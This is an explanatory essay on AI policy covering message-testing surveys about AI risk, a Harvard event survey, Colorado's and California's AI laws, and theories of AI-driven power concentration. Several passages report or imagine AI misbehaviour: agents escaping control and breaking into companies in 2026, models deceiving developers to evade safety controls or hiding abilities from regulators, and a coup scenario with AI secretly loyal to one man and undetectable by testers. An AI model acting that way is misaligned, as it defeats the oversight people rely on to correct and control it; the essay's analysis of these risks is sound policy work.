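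The researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, as a wiki survey does. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total, so chance should have had little effect on the averages, at least for these messages.

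Jobs came first and existential risk last. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People tended to pick messages about inequality and mental health as least compelling, although much of mental health's low score came from a single message about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning people chose its other messages as most and least compelling about equally often.

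In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract nonetheless calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

This order mixes present and future harms. Weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic risk, and messages about them did better than messages about inequality, which AI may already be increasing. The weapons messages appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that world events had made weapons seem more pressing at the time. That is plausible, but it also means that people can respond to a warning of mass death when they can imagine how it would happen.

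The test measures something different from the risk rankings in other exercises, because nobody asked the 1,063 respondents which outcome would be worst or most likely. A taxi driver may think extinction far worse than losing his fares and still sign only the petition about driverless cars, because he knows what he wants the council to do. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control, so people may worry a good deal about existential risk even though it came last here.

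The winning messages may not lead to action either. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Choosing a message as compelling in a survey is easier than writing to a representative, and the researchers did not check whether any participants later wrote to one.

The researchers consider extinction a serious danger and want policies against it, so they had no motive to make it look unimportant in their results. But they were looking for effective messages, and they propose to campaign on jobs and children first. Public anger about a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide, for instance, could lead to independent audits and testing before release, which might later help against catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign could also lead only to age limits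 on chatbots.

Haven made nearly the same proposal to the Senate from the opposite starting point. She thought present-day harms deserved priority for their own sake and argued that laws against them would create the means to catch new dangers later.

### An evening about extinction at Harvard

Five headlines take a minute or two to read, whereas an audience at Harvard University spent about an hour on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for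 the last 13 minutes.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report how opinions changed among 89 of the roughly 180 attendees, who completed a survey both before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

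The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, partly because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so it could move only in large steps. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it, and six lowered it.

Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average increase of 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but these numbers are too small to interpret.

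People who spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are likely to be interested in the idea already, so this was not a typical audience. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Afterwards, 96% agreed. Some may have raised their answers because they had just heard a speaker who plainly hoped they would, and Soares was also one of the two people reporting the results. The survey also had no comparison group of people who didn't attend.

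The main difficulty in judging whether concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about present-day harms is that Kestin and Soares asked nothing about those harms. Besides the probability, they asked people how confident they were, whether they agreed that extinction should be a priority, what their occupation was and how much they had heard before. The statement about priorities places extinction "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", so people could agree with it without ranking extinction above biased software or unemployment. The audience may have left caring less about those problems, or more, and Kestin and Soares could have found out by asking two further questions before and after.

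### From an evening to several days

A citizens' panel on AI would differ from both studies in ways that could increase or reduce crowding out. Its members would hear from someone who expects catastrophe, someone who considers it fantasy, and perhaps someone an algorithm had wrongly refused a job. They could question all three and then argue among themselves. In the experiments, the people who read about extinction saw no opposing arguments. At Harvard, the objections came from a moderator drawing out the speaker's case, not from a witness defending her own.

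The Harvard result gives organizers one reason to be careful. A panel chosen by lottery will consist mostly of people who know little about AI risk, and in the Harvard group, newcomers changed their estimates the most within an hour. Fifteen volunteers at a book event are weak evidence about anyone else, but if newcomers do respond strongly to a good speaker, the choice of witnesses could matter as much as their arguments. Newcomers' estimates might also fall back after they hear a reply, which a survey at the end of the evening can't show.

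*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that alarm about an unprecedented threat favours the authority of industry insiders over democratic deliberation. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a related complaint that news coverage treats people from the industry credulously and gives outside critics little attention. A panel could repeat this pattern by inviting a famous laboratory scientist to talk about extinction and a junior researcher to talk about bias, so that its members would be comparing the speakers as well as the risks.

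A deliberative panel also has to divide limited time among topics. Reading about extinction didn't take away from the time Hoes and Gilardi's participants had to rate misinformation, but a panel that spends five of its eight sessions on loss of control has three left for everything else. Its members must then agree on a short list of recommendations, and they could leave out discrimination even if they had become more worried about it during the week. To find out whether hearing about extinction made the difference, an organizer would need several groups, some hearing about it first and others last, and would have to ask members about each risk along the way.

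## Does accountability cover both kinds of risk?

Accountability covers both kinds of risk only in part. People who fear biased hiring software and people who fear a runaway system can both support audits, incident reports, liability and protection for whistleblowers. But two American state laws that put the idea into practice have little in common. Colorado's act on automated decisions gives people an explanation and a review of the decision when software has helped to turn them down. California's SB 53 makes developers of the most advanced models report on catastrophic risk. A company could fully obey either law and do nothing about the harm the other addresses.

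A company is accountable when it has to explain its conduct to someone who can make it change or pay. In an audit, outsiders check a system against a standard, which can cover biased lending or assistance in making a pathogen. Regulators learn from incident reports that something has gone wrong, whether a welfare system has cut off the wrong families or an AI agent has broken into another company's computers. Liability makes developers pay for damage, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Whistleblower protection lets an employee report a worrying test result without losing her job.

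People can support these tools without deciding which danger is worse. That may be one reason Americans in the 2023 wiki survey preferred statements about governance to statements about any single danger.

Later polls had similar results. In a Carnegie Endowment survey of Californians (2025), significant majorities favoured protecting whistleblowers and protecting workers whose jobs AI threatens. In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults by the campaign group Demand Progress, 54% wanted more government oversight even if it slowed AI down, and 23% wanted faster progress even with less oversight. In the same poll, 59% said that people who suffer from "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" should be able to hold developers or deployers liable. That wording suggests bad advice or a wrongly refused loan, so we can infer little about what the same people would want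 done about an escaped agent.

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing why

In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of cooperation an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure for different, even conflicting, reasons. He was thinking mainly of judges. One judge may find an employee's dismissal unlawful on free speech grounds, and another on grounds of fair procedure. They can give her the job back without settling whose theory is better.

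Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed applying the idea to AI policy. They feared that researchers worried about near-term problems would compete with those worried about long-term ones for politicians' attention, and that politicians would start to treat the two as rival interest groups. As a warning, they cited nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between two leading scientists in 2003 became a caricature of the whole field. They found a more hopeful example in the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists continued to agree closely on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty.

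The missile scientists had an easier task, though, because they all opposed the same weapon, while people who agree on AI audits may want auditors to examine different systems.

Stix and Maas give two conditions for such an agreement. The dispute must look intractable, either because nobody can resolve it soon or because there is no time to argue it through. There must also be an urgent practical problem that both sides want to solve. Both conditions plausibly hold for AI. Experts still disagree enormously about the chance of extinction, and by 2026 AI agents were breaking into real companies. But Stix and Maas admit that urgency and intractability are judgments that others may contest.

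Stix and Maas expected agreement in several areas, including the publication of research. One person wants AI researchers to think harder before they publish because criminals may exploit the results. Another worries about where open development of very advanced systems will lead. Both can support the same rule on publication. Stix and Maas suggest the same approach for military AI, disinformation, and opaque systems that shape what people see and believe.

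They also explain that such an agreement can break down because the parties never worked out its limits. Suppose two groups campaign together for audits of AI products. If the most dangerous work then moves to models that companies use only internally, one group will want auditors inside the laboratories, while the other will still want them checking hiring software. Agreeing early can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

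The last danger Stix and Maas describe matters most for accountability. People who agree loosely may settle on a principle, such as that developers should act responsibly, and never agree on a measure, such as a certificate that requires particular safety tests. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because people stop discussing their differences and still get no policy. Sunstein had made a similar distinction, observing that people can agree that murder is wrong and still disagree about abortion. "AI companies should be accountable" is a principle, and two people who support it may still disagree about a rule that specifies which company must report which event to which office.

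### Accountability to the public

The Citizens' Track on AI, whose motto is "Agency, Alignment & Accountability", campaigns to build public deliberation into international AI governance. It launched its white paper in July 2026 at an event alongside the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*. One of the authors is Tim Davies, who chronicled the People's Panel in 2023.

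The campaign's concerns cover both kinds of risk. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, his summary of the paper, Davies warns that AI may become "misaligned with public interest, human rights, sustainable development and safety". Accountability would come from "social license, community audit and hard civic power". Roughly, companies would need the public's continuing consent, the people a system affects would examine it themselves, and citizens would have some way to force a response.

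Community assemblies would discuss AI locally, and global forums would set up "docking points" where officials hear and engage with the results. The People's Panel had no such arrangement. The assemblies had not started by September 2026, when Citizens' Track on AI was still inviting people to workshops to help design a toolkit for running them.

Under this scheme, companies, governments and international bodies would all have to answer to the public. That could help with either kind of risk, but a community audit suits present-day harms much better. When a computer stops families' benefits, they have the letters, know their own circumstances and can compare cases. They can't easily find out whether a model would help somebody build a virus, because the testing requires specialists and access to the model, and publishing the detailed results could be dangerous.

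"Alignment" also has two meanings here. AI safety researchers usually call a system aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. Davies uses the word for models and policies that match the public's interests. A surveillance system that does exactly what a government wants would be aligned in the first sense but could fail badly in the second. Two supporters of the motto could therefore be asking for different things, and Davies does not say in his summary which risks the assemblies should take up first.

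### Turned down by software in Colorado

Colorado's current law replaces one passed in 2024 that never took effect. The earlier law would have required companies to assess the impact of systems used in important decisions, manage the risk of discrimination and make disclosures to the state attorney general. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026), Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to block it. The US Justice Department joined the case, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech. On May 14 the governor signed the narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

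Suppose a landlord in Denver uses software to score rental applicants and rejects Maria because of her score. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, he must already have disclosed that he uses such software, for example by posting a prominent notice where people apply. Within 30 days of rejecting her, he must explain in plain language what part the software played in the decision. He must also tell her how to find out the product's name, who developed it and what kinds of personal data it used.

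Perhaps the software confused Maria with someone a previous landlord had evicted. She can ask how to get the record corrected and ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, and look at the relevant evidence rather than simply defer to the score. But the landlord has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and Maria has no right to have the score itself corrected.

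If the landlord ignores her, Maria cannot sue him under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it. If he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must normally allow 60 days for that, but he can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. If Maria believes the software disadvantages people of her race, she can still sue under existing discrimination law. A court would then divide the fault between the landlord and the developer. In most cases, neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

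Enforcement will probably be limited. For the budget year ending in mid-2027, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the act, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general has also agreed to delay enforcement while xAI's case proceeds. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that companies must still comply from January 1, but the federal court may decide when enforcement can begin.

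The detailed rules were still in draft in late October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw objected that this promise is not binding.

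Most of what Colorado dropped from its AI law resembled an audit or an incident report. Companies that use these systems no longer need a risk management policy or an impact assessment, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains. Colorado also dropped the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days, according to Jones Walker.

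This weakens the law even against discrimination, because Maria sees only her own case. A biased system could give every rejected applicant a plausible explanation while rejecting far more people from one group than from another. An annual assessment had a better chance of finding that pattern.

### Reporting a catastrophe before it happens

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, with an effective date of January 1, 2026. He had vetoed a stricter version, SB 1047, the year before, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The act applies to frontier models, and Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four duties for their developers:

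- publish a framework for managing risk
- post a report before offering a new frontier model to others
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- report critical safety incidents

As signed, the act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below the million deaths Saeri and colleagues used with their experts. The incident must also involve a particular kind of harm or failure, such as help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. Losses of $1 billion to black families over ten years from a lender's software would not meet this definition.

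The assessments sent to the emergency office include summaries of the risk from models that a developer uses only internally. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident, according to Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. But a digest published by CalMatters shows that the act exempts the incident reports and risk assessments from the state's public records law. There are good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous capability secret, but this means developers are accountable to officials, and citizens have to trust that the officials read what they receive.

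Even whistleblower protection, the most general-sounding of the four tools, is narrower in the act. It covers people who disclose dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or violations of the act itself, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An engineer could rely on it if she revealed that her employer's model makes it easier to produce a nerve agent, but she would normally have to rely on other laws if she revealed that the model ranks women's job applications lower.

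| | Colorado, SB 26-189 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Businesses that use automated systems in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education or public services, and the developers that supply them | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties for large ones |
| What triggers it | A system materially influences a decision about a person; further duties follow if the decision goes against her | A developer prepares to release a new model, assesses catastrophic risk or has a critical safety incident |
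| What they must report | Notice and an explanation to the person; technical information from developer to user | Framework and release report to the public; risk assessments and incidents to the Office of Emergency Services |
| What remedy follows | Data correction and human review; action by the attorney general; lawsuits under existing discrimination law | Civil penalties, which the attorney general enforces |
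| Status in late October 2026 | Signed, with draft rules; applies from January 1, 2027 | In effect since January 1, 2026 |

The same company can fall under both laws, but it will often be able to avoid Colorado's. A general chatbot stays outside that act if nobody markets or intends it for decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, and if its terms of use forbid using it for them. The other law probably doesn't cover Maria's case, because the software that rejected her is very unlikely to be a frontier model and her rejection is not a catastrophe.

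A legislature could write a broader law that protects whistleblowers who report any serious danger and has auditors check AI systems for both bias and weapons expertise. It would then have to decide how many auditors to hire and where to send them first. With a budget like Colorado's, which covers less than half an employee, it would face that decision quickly.

### What participants in the Stanford deliberation had in front of them

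In October 2025, before Colorado replaced its first AI law, Stanford researchers brought ordinary Americans together to discuss that law's proposals. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 people.

The method is a deliberative poll, which surveys participants before and after the usual learning and discussion. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes another Stanford poll, in which a control group answered both surveys without deliberating. If the control group's views change as much as those of the people who deliberated, the cause is more likely to be something in the news than the discussion.

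The lab's summary of the Colorado exercise gives the subjects and group sizes but no figures for how opinions changed. On a question that divides people evenly, chance alone could separate the two national groups by about nine percentage points after the discussion, and the two Colorado groups by about 18, so smaller differences would not mean much. Tracking how each person's answers changed would give a more precise result, but 52 participants in Colorado would still be too few to detect any but large shifts.

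Participants discussed accountability through an agenda that covered AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use predictive systems. The proposals did not deal with generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and the agents that escaped control in 2026. A participant could want a human to review every rejected job application without having decided whether a laboratory should need permission to train a larger model. Support for the Colorado proposals also would not mean that participants thought catastrophe unimportant.

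### When nobody is left to sue

The main objection to accountability as a shared theme is that much of it comes after harm has occurred. A lender that wrongly refused a loan can reconsider and pay damages, but there may be too little money to compensate the victims of a catastrophe, and no one would be left to compensate after extinction.

The problem arises even with disasters far less severe than extinction, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $1 trillion has a new model with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion. But the company can pay at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would therefore save money by skipping a $20 billion precaution that would remove the danger, leaving everyone else to bear nearly all of the expected damage, which is fifty times the cost of the precaution.

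Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, but insurers can run out of money too. Courts could award extra damages after small accidents that might have been far worse, which would make developers take the larger risk into account earlier. This works only if small accidents come first and courts can judge how bad things might have been. So people who worry mainly about extinction have good reason to want developers to need a regulator's approval before they train or release a dangerous model, as drug companies do before they sell a medicine.

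Some present-day harms are also hard to repair. Damages can't restore a year spent in prison after a wrongful arrest, or a home a family lost because a computer stopped its benefits. Colorado's first law would have required companies to look for discrimination before a case reached court. The choice between acting before harm and acting after it therefore comes up for both kinds of risk, although acting afterwards is impossible in the case of extinction.

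Defenders of accountability can reply, rightly, that it means more than lawsuits, because reporting and audits also work before harm occurs. Under California's SB-53, developers must post a report before they release a new frontier model, and an employee can warn the authorities while a model is still in the laboratory. An audit could catch a model giving detailed help with a pathogen before anyone falls ill. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that the act is meant to tell governments what these systems can do and how developers manage catastrophic risk, which they need to know in order to respond.

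But a warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a developer assesses its next model honestly, finds a 5% chance of catastrophe and tells the state. None of the four duties that Mayer Brown lists requires it to wait for the state's approval, so it can go ahead if its own published framework permits the release. Bad publicity or a refusal by its staff might stop it in a particular case, but the law doesn't ensure that either will.

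Incident reporting also has a gap for near misses. As signed, SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a duty to report that break-in would have depended mostly on the deception rule. Near misses like this are among the most useful warnings a regulator could get, and companies sometimes notice them late, as Anthropic did with the break-ins by its own models.

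Requiring permission would not remove all these difficulties, because the regulator would rely on much the same tests as an auditor, and a model that hides its abilities could fool both. But when the evidence is unclear, a permission law makes the developer wait until it has convinced the regulator, whereas a reporting law lets it proceed unless someone finds both a reason and the power to stop it.

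People who agree on accountability can easily disagree about that default. Waiting makes sense to someone who thinks the first serious mistake could be impossible to recover from. For someone concerned with Maria's flat, waiting would mean licensing the software used by thousands of landlords, employers and lenders, most of whom could correct a mistake if they had to. That person might accept licences for a few frontier laboratories in return for allies' support, or might oppose them because a licence that only the largest companies can afford could give those companies even more power.

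## Does concentration of power cover both kinds of risk?

Many of the things people fear from AI, from unfair treatment by an employer's software to a military coup, involve someone having too much power over others. Concentration of power therefore links present-day harms and catastrophic risk more naturally than accountability, which is a response to harm rather than a cause of it. Saeri and colleagues' experts rated concentration of power among the five most severe AI risks.

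Still, the theme fits some dangers much better than others. It fits the case of a president using AI to seize a country, but not a future in which people lose their influence to machines and nobody in particular gains it. People who agree that power is too concentrated can also disagree about what to do, including whether developers should let anyone download their models.

### Small harms that add up

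Most writing about existential risk from AI describes one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, identifies another route, which she calls accumulative. Smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

In her scenario, set in 2040, deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

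Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

On this account, reducing disinformation today may also make a future blackout easier to survive. Kasirzadeh concludes that it is a mistake to treat social and existential risks as separate subjects. But she does not claim that every social harm could contribute to extinction, and she leaves open how to tell when the damage is approaching a dangerous threshold. Her argument is therefore a reason to study how harms combine, but regulators can't yet use it to determine which harms matter most for survival.

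Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, and the world did recover from the pandemic. This is the weakest step in her argument, because the collapse would have to be permanent to be existential.

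Concentrated power accounts for only some of the dangers in the scenario. In it, a few technology companies control AI, which worsens inequality, and surveillance gives governments more power over citizens. But small private laboratories also use widely available AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Breaking up the largest companies would not remove that danger, because it comes from too many people having a powerful tool.

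### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because institutions can't function without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so even a dictator has to keep some of them willing to cooperate.

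AI could remove this dependence in stages:

1. A company replaces workers with AI because it is cheaper and faster, and its rivals have to do the same or lose business.
2. People earn less, so they have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits and less from workers, so they have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Countries that live off oil revenue are a partial precedent.
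4. AI takes over police and military work from officers who might have refused an order.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

People might stay comfortable for a long time while losing their say over what happens. In a worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Either could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying its owner.

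Taxing AI to pay everyone an income would replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make citizens depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They still suggest taxing AI revenue, along with requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting AI ownership of assets. They expect measures that restrict AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping the process.

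Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate voting. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still need millions of other people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and that we have never seen voting survive where states didn't need this from people. There is no direct evidence for either side, because no country has yet had machines do nearly everything.

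The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve until it can do most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh's account and this one, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption such scenarios share. A war, a financial crash or legislation could interrupt that progress.

"Concentration" is a slightly misleading word for gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this danger as unintentional and as involving many agents, with no single culprit or defining event. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will hand over much of their power to AI systems, and they distinguish this from the more familiar concern that AI will concentrate power in a small group of humans.

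### A coup without soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by contrast, the nonprofit research group Forethought warns about people using AI to seize power. Someone who wants to take over a country today needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will cooperate. Forethought argues that advanced AI could make both unnecessary, and identifies three ways this might happen. Leaders could insist on AI systems that openly obey them above everyone else. Developers could build systems secretly loyal to one person. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

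One of Forethought's scenarios combines all three. In 2030, the US government merges the development of the most advanced AI into one project, led by a man called Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to make every future system secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, and outside testers can't detect it because the project's AI is far ahead of theirs. The military starts using drones, tanks and communication networks with this loyalty built in. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

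An AI-enabled coup would require AI far beyond what existed in 2025. The AI would have to outperform the best human experts at strategy and weapons development, and some of Forethought's scenarios also require robots that can replace soldiers. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, but Forethought describes that deception as basic and easy to discover. People clearly have the motive to seize power, since more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have coups, largely because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions, and automation could remove that protection.

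Forethought and Kulveit et al. both start from the observation that rulers have always needed other people. They reach different conclusions because Forethought asks what an ambitious person would do once that need was gone, whereas Kulveit et al. think ordinary competition would be enough to cause disaster.

The two dangers could also occur together. In a LessWrong discussion of the coup research, *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to seize power and would have few humans available to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then take power for itself, and one person's misuse of AI would lead to everyone, including that person, losing control of it.

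### The companies that already have the power

Researchers who study present-day harms have described those harms in terms of power for years. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025), a report by Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, argues that a few companies dominate AI because they control the data, the computing infrastructure and the money. New AI companies can't grow without using the largest companies' infrastructure. Employers, banks and immigration authorities use AI on people who often can't refuse it, see how it works or challenge its decisions.

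This critique does not depend on AI becoming superhuman, or even on its working well, since a family can lose its benefits because of a bad prediction. Brennan and her colleagues support their case with more than a decade of examples from systems already in use. The three accounts of catastrophe rest on historical comparisons and imagined scenarios, so their evidence is of a weaker kind, though this is unavoidable for events that haven't happened.

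AI Now is also suspicious of the premise behind much of the work on catastrophe. Its researchers complain of a misplaced focus on "the moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds", and say that talk of artificial general intelligence benefits the companies that claim to be building it by making one future look inevitable. Someone who accepts this will object that the Reeves scenario takes the companies' promises at face value and directs attention away from what they do now.

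AI Now's proposals include strict bans on the most harmful uses, an end to companies evaluating their own products, and support for organized workers. AI Now also welcomes antitrust cases and approves of the US Justice Department's request that a court make Google sell its Chrome browser.

### One benefits office, four diagnoses

The four accounts would overlap if a government dismissed the 5,000 clerks who decide benefit claims and replaced them with an AI system from one company.

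AI Now would look first at the claimants. A disabled man loses his payments, nobody can explain why, and the company now has a contract that the government would struggle to cancel. Forethought would worry that the prime minister could order the system to delay payments before an election in districts that vote for the opposition. Some of the clerks would have refused such an order, and at least one would probably have told a newspaper.

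Kulveit and colleagues would see a danger even if the prime minister were honest and every payment correct. As other offices and companies make the same choice, the state needs fewer of its citizens, and politicians have less reason to care what happens to them. Kasirzadeh would count the office as one more weak point, because if a cyberattack stopped the system during a wider crisis, there would be no trained clerks left to pay people by hand.

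These problems have different remedies. A right of appeal would help the disabled man, but a second supplier would do more to limit the company's power over the government. Neither would give citizens back the influence they had when the state needed their work. Keeping some clerks, with the authority to overrule the system and refuse unlawful orders, would help with all four problems, though it would cost money.

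Here the theme is useful because it shows a connection between present harms and catastrophic risks that is easy to miss when they are labelled separately. People can bargain with the powerful, or refuse them, when the powerful need their cooperation. AI Now wants workers to use that leverage today to influence how employers use AI and eventually what the industry builds. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage as AI alternatives appear, and Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience might fail against a ruler with an AI workforce. A trade unionist defending her members' jobs and a researcher worried about coups therefore have a reason to work together.

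They can also agree on outside scrutiny and on giving the public more say. Forethought wants independent auditors, whistleblower protections, and information for representatives of all major parties. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find. Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative democratic processes. But they doubt that giving voters more direct control would be enough, since AI could also influence what voters want.

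The agreement is weaker on limiting dominant companies. Suppose a court split the largest AI company into ten. AI Now would have good reason to welcome this. Forethought mostly would too, because ten companies with similar abilities could check one another's systems for hidden loyalties. But competition drives the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Ten rivals might replace workers faster than a monopoly would, and each would have less freedom to slow down. So a breakup would reduce the owner's power over other people, but it might not help people keep control of AI.

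### Should developers publish their models?

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission, alter it and remove its safeguards.

The best argument for publishing weights is that it makes exclusive access impossible. Once a newspaper or a poor country has copied a model, the company can't cut off its access. Outside researchers can examine the model for bias or hidden loyalties without the company's permission. Forethought accepts that making every capability public would do the most to stop a small group from having AI that nobody else has.

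The best argument against publishing model weights is that nobody can take them back. If a published model helps people design pathogens, every copy will go on doing so. Openness might even make coups easier. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes its title from an Anthropic model that makes cyberattacks faster and less dependent on expertise. The post argues that once open models have comparable abilities, a much smaller group will be able to cause serious political disruption, and may need only to strike at the right moment.

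Publishing weights also spreads less power than it seems to, because a model is of limited use without computers to run it. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. A university with the same weights might run a few hundred. It could compete with the company at tasks that need only a few copies, which may well include designing a pathogen, but not at tasks that need an enormous workforce, such as, probably, overpowering a government's military research.

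If this is right, publication is a good check on a company that dominates chatbots or translation software, but a poor one on a company with superhuman AI. With superhuman AI, publication would give many people the means to do great damage and still leave the company far ahead.

Forethought would give different people access to different AI capabilities. The public could use most AI for strategy and planning. Hacking tools would go first to those who protect critical systems, and AI that can do AI research would go to a company's employees and auditors. Military research would stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it. This is more sensible than either extreme, but somebody has to decide who counts as trusted, and people who see the government as the main danger won't be reassured by a list the government draws up.

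### Should only a few companies have a licence?

Supporters of licensing can argue that it divides power instead of concentrating it, because a company would need a regulator's approval to train or release its most advanced models. Forethought lists required approval for certain dangerous projects as one way to distribute authority between companies and governments.

Licensing a small number of developers also makes close inspection possible, because a regulator could do it properly at four companies but not at four hundred. To look for a secret loyalty, auditors may need the model itself, its training data, the code and a record of every change to that code.

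Opponents answer that licences protect the companies that already have them. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million spends half. Forethought points out that advanced AI already has many features of a natural monopoly, with huge initial costs and low costs for each extra customer, and that a leading company might lobby for restrictions on its rivals to stay ahead. Officials would also find it very hard to take a licence away once the army, the hospitals and the tax office all depended on three licensed companies.

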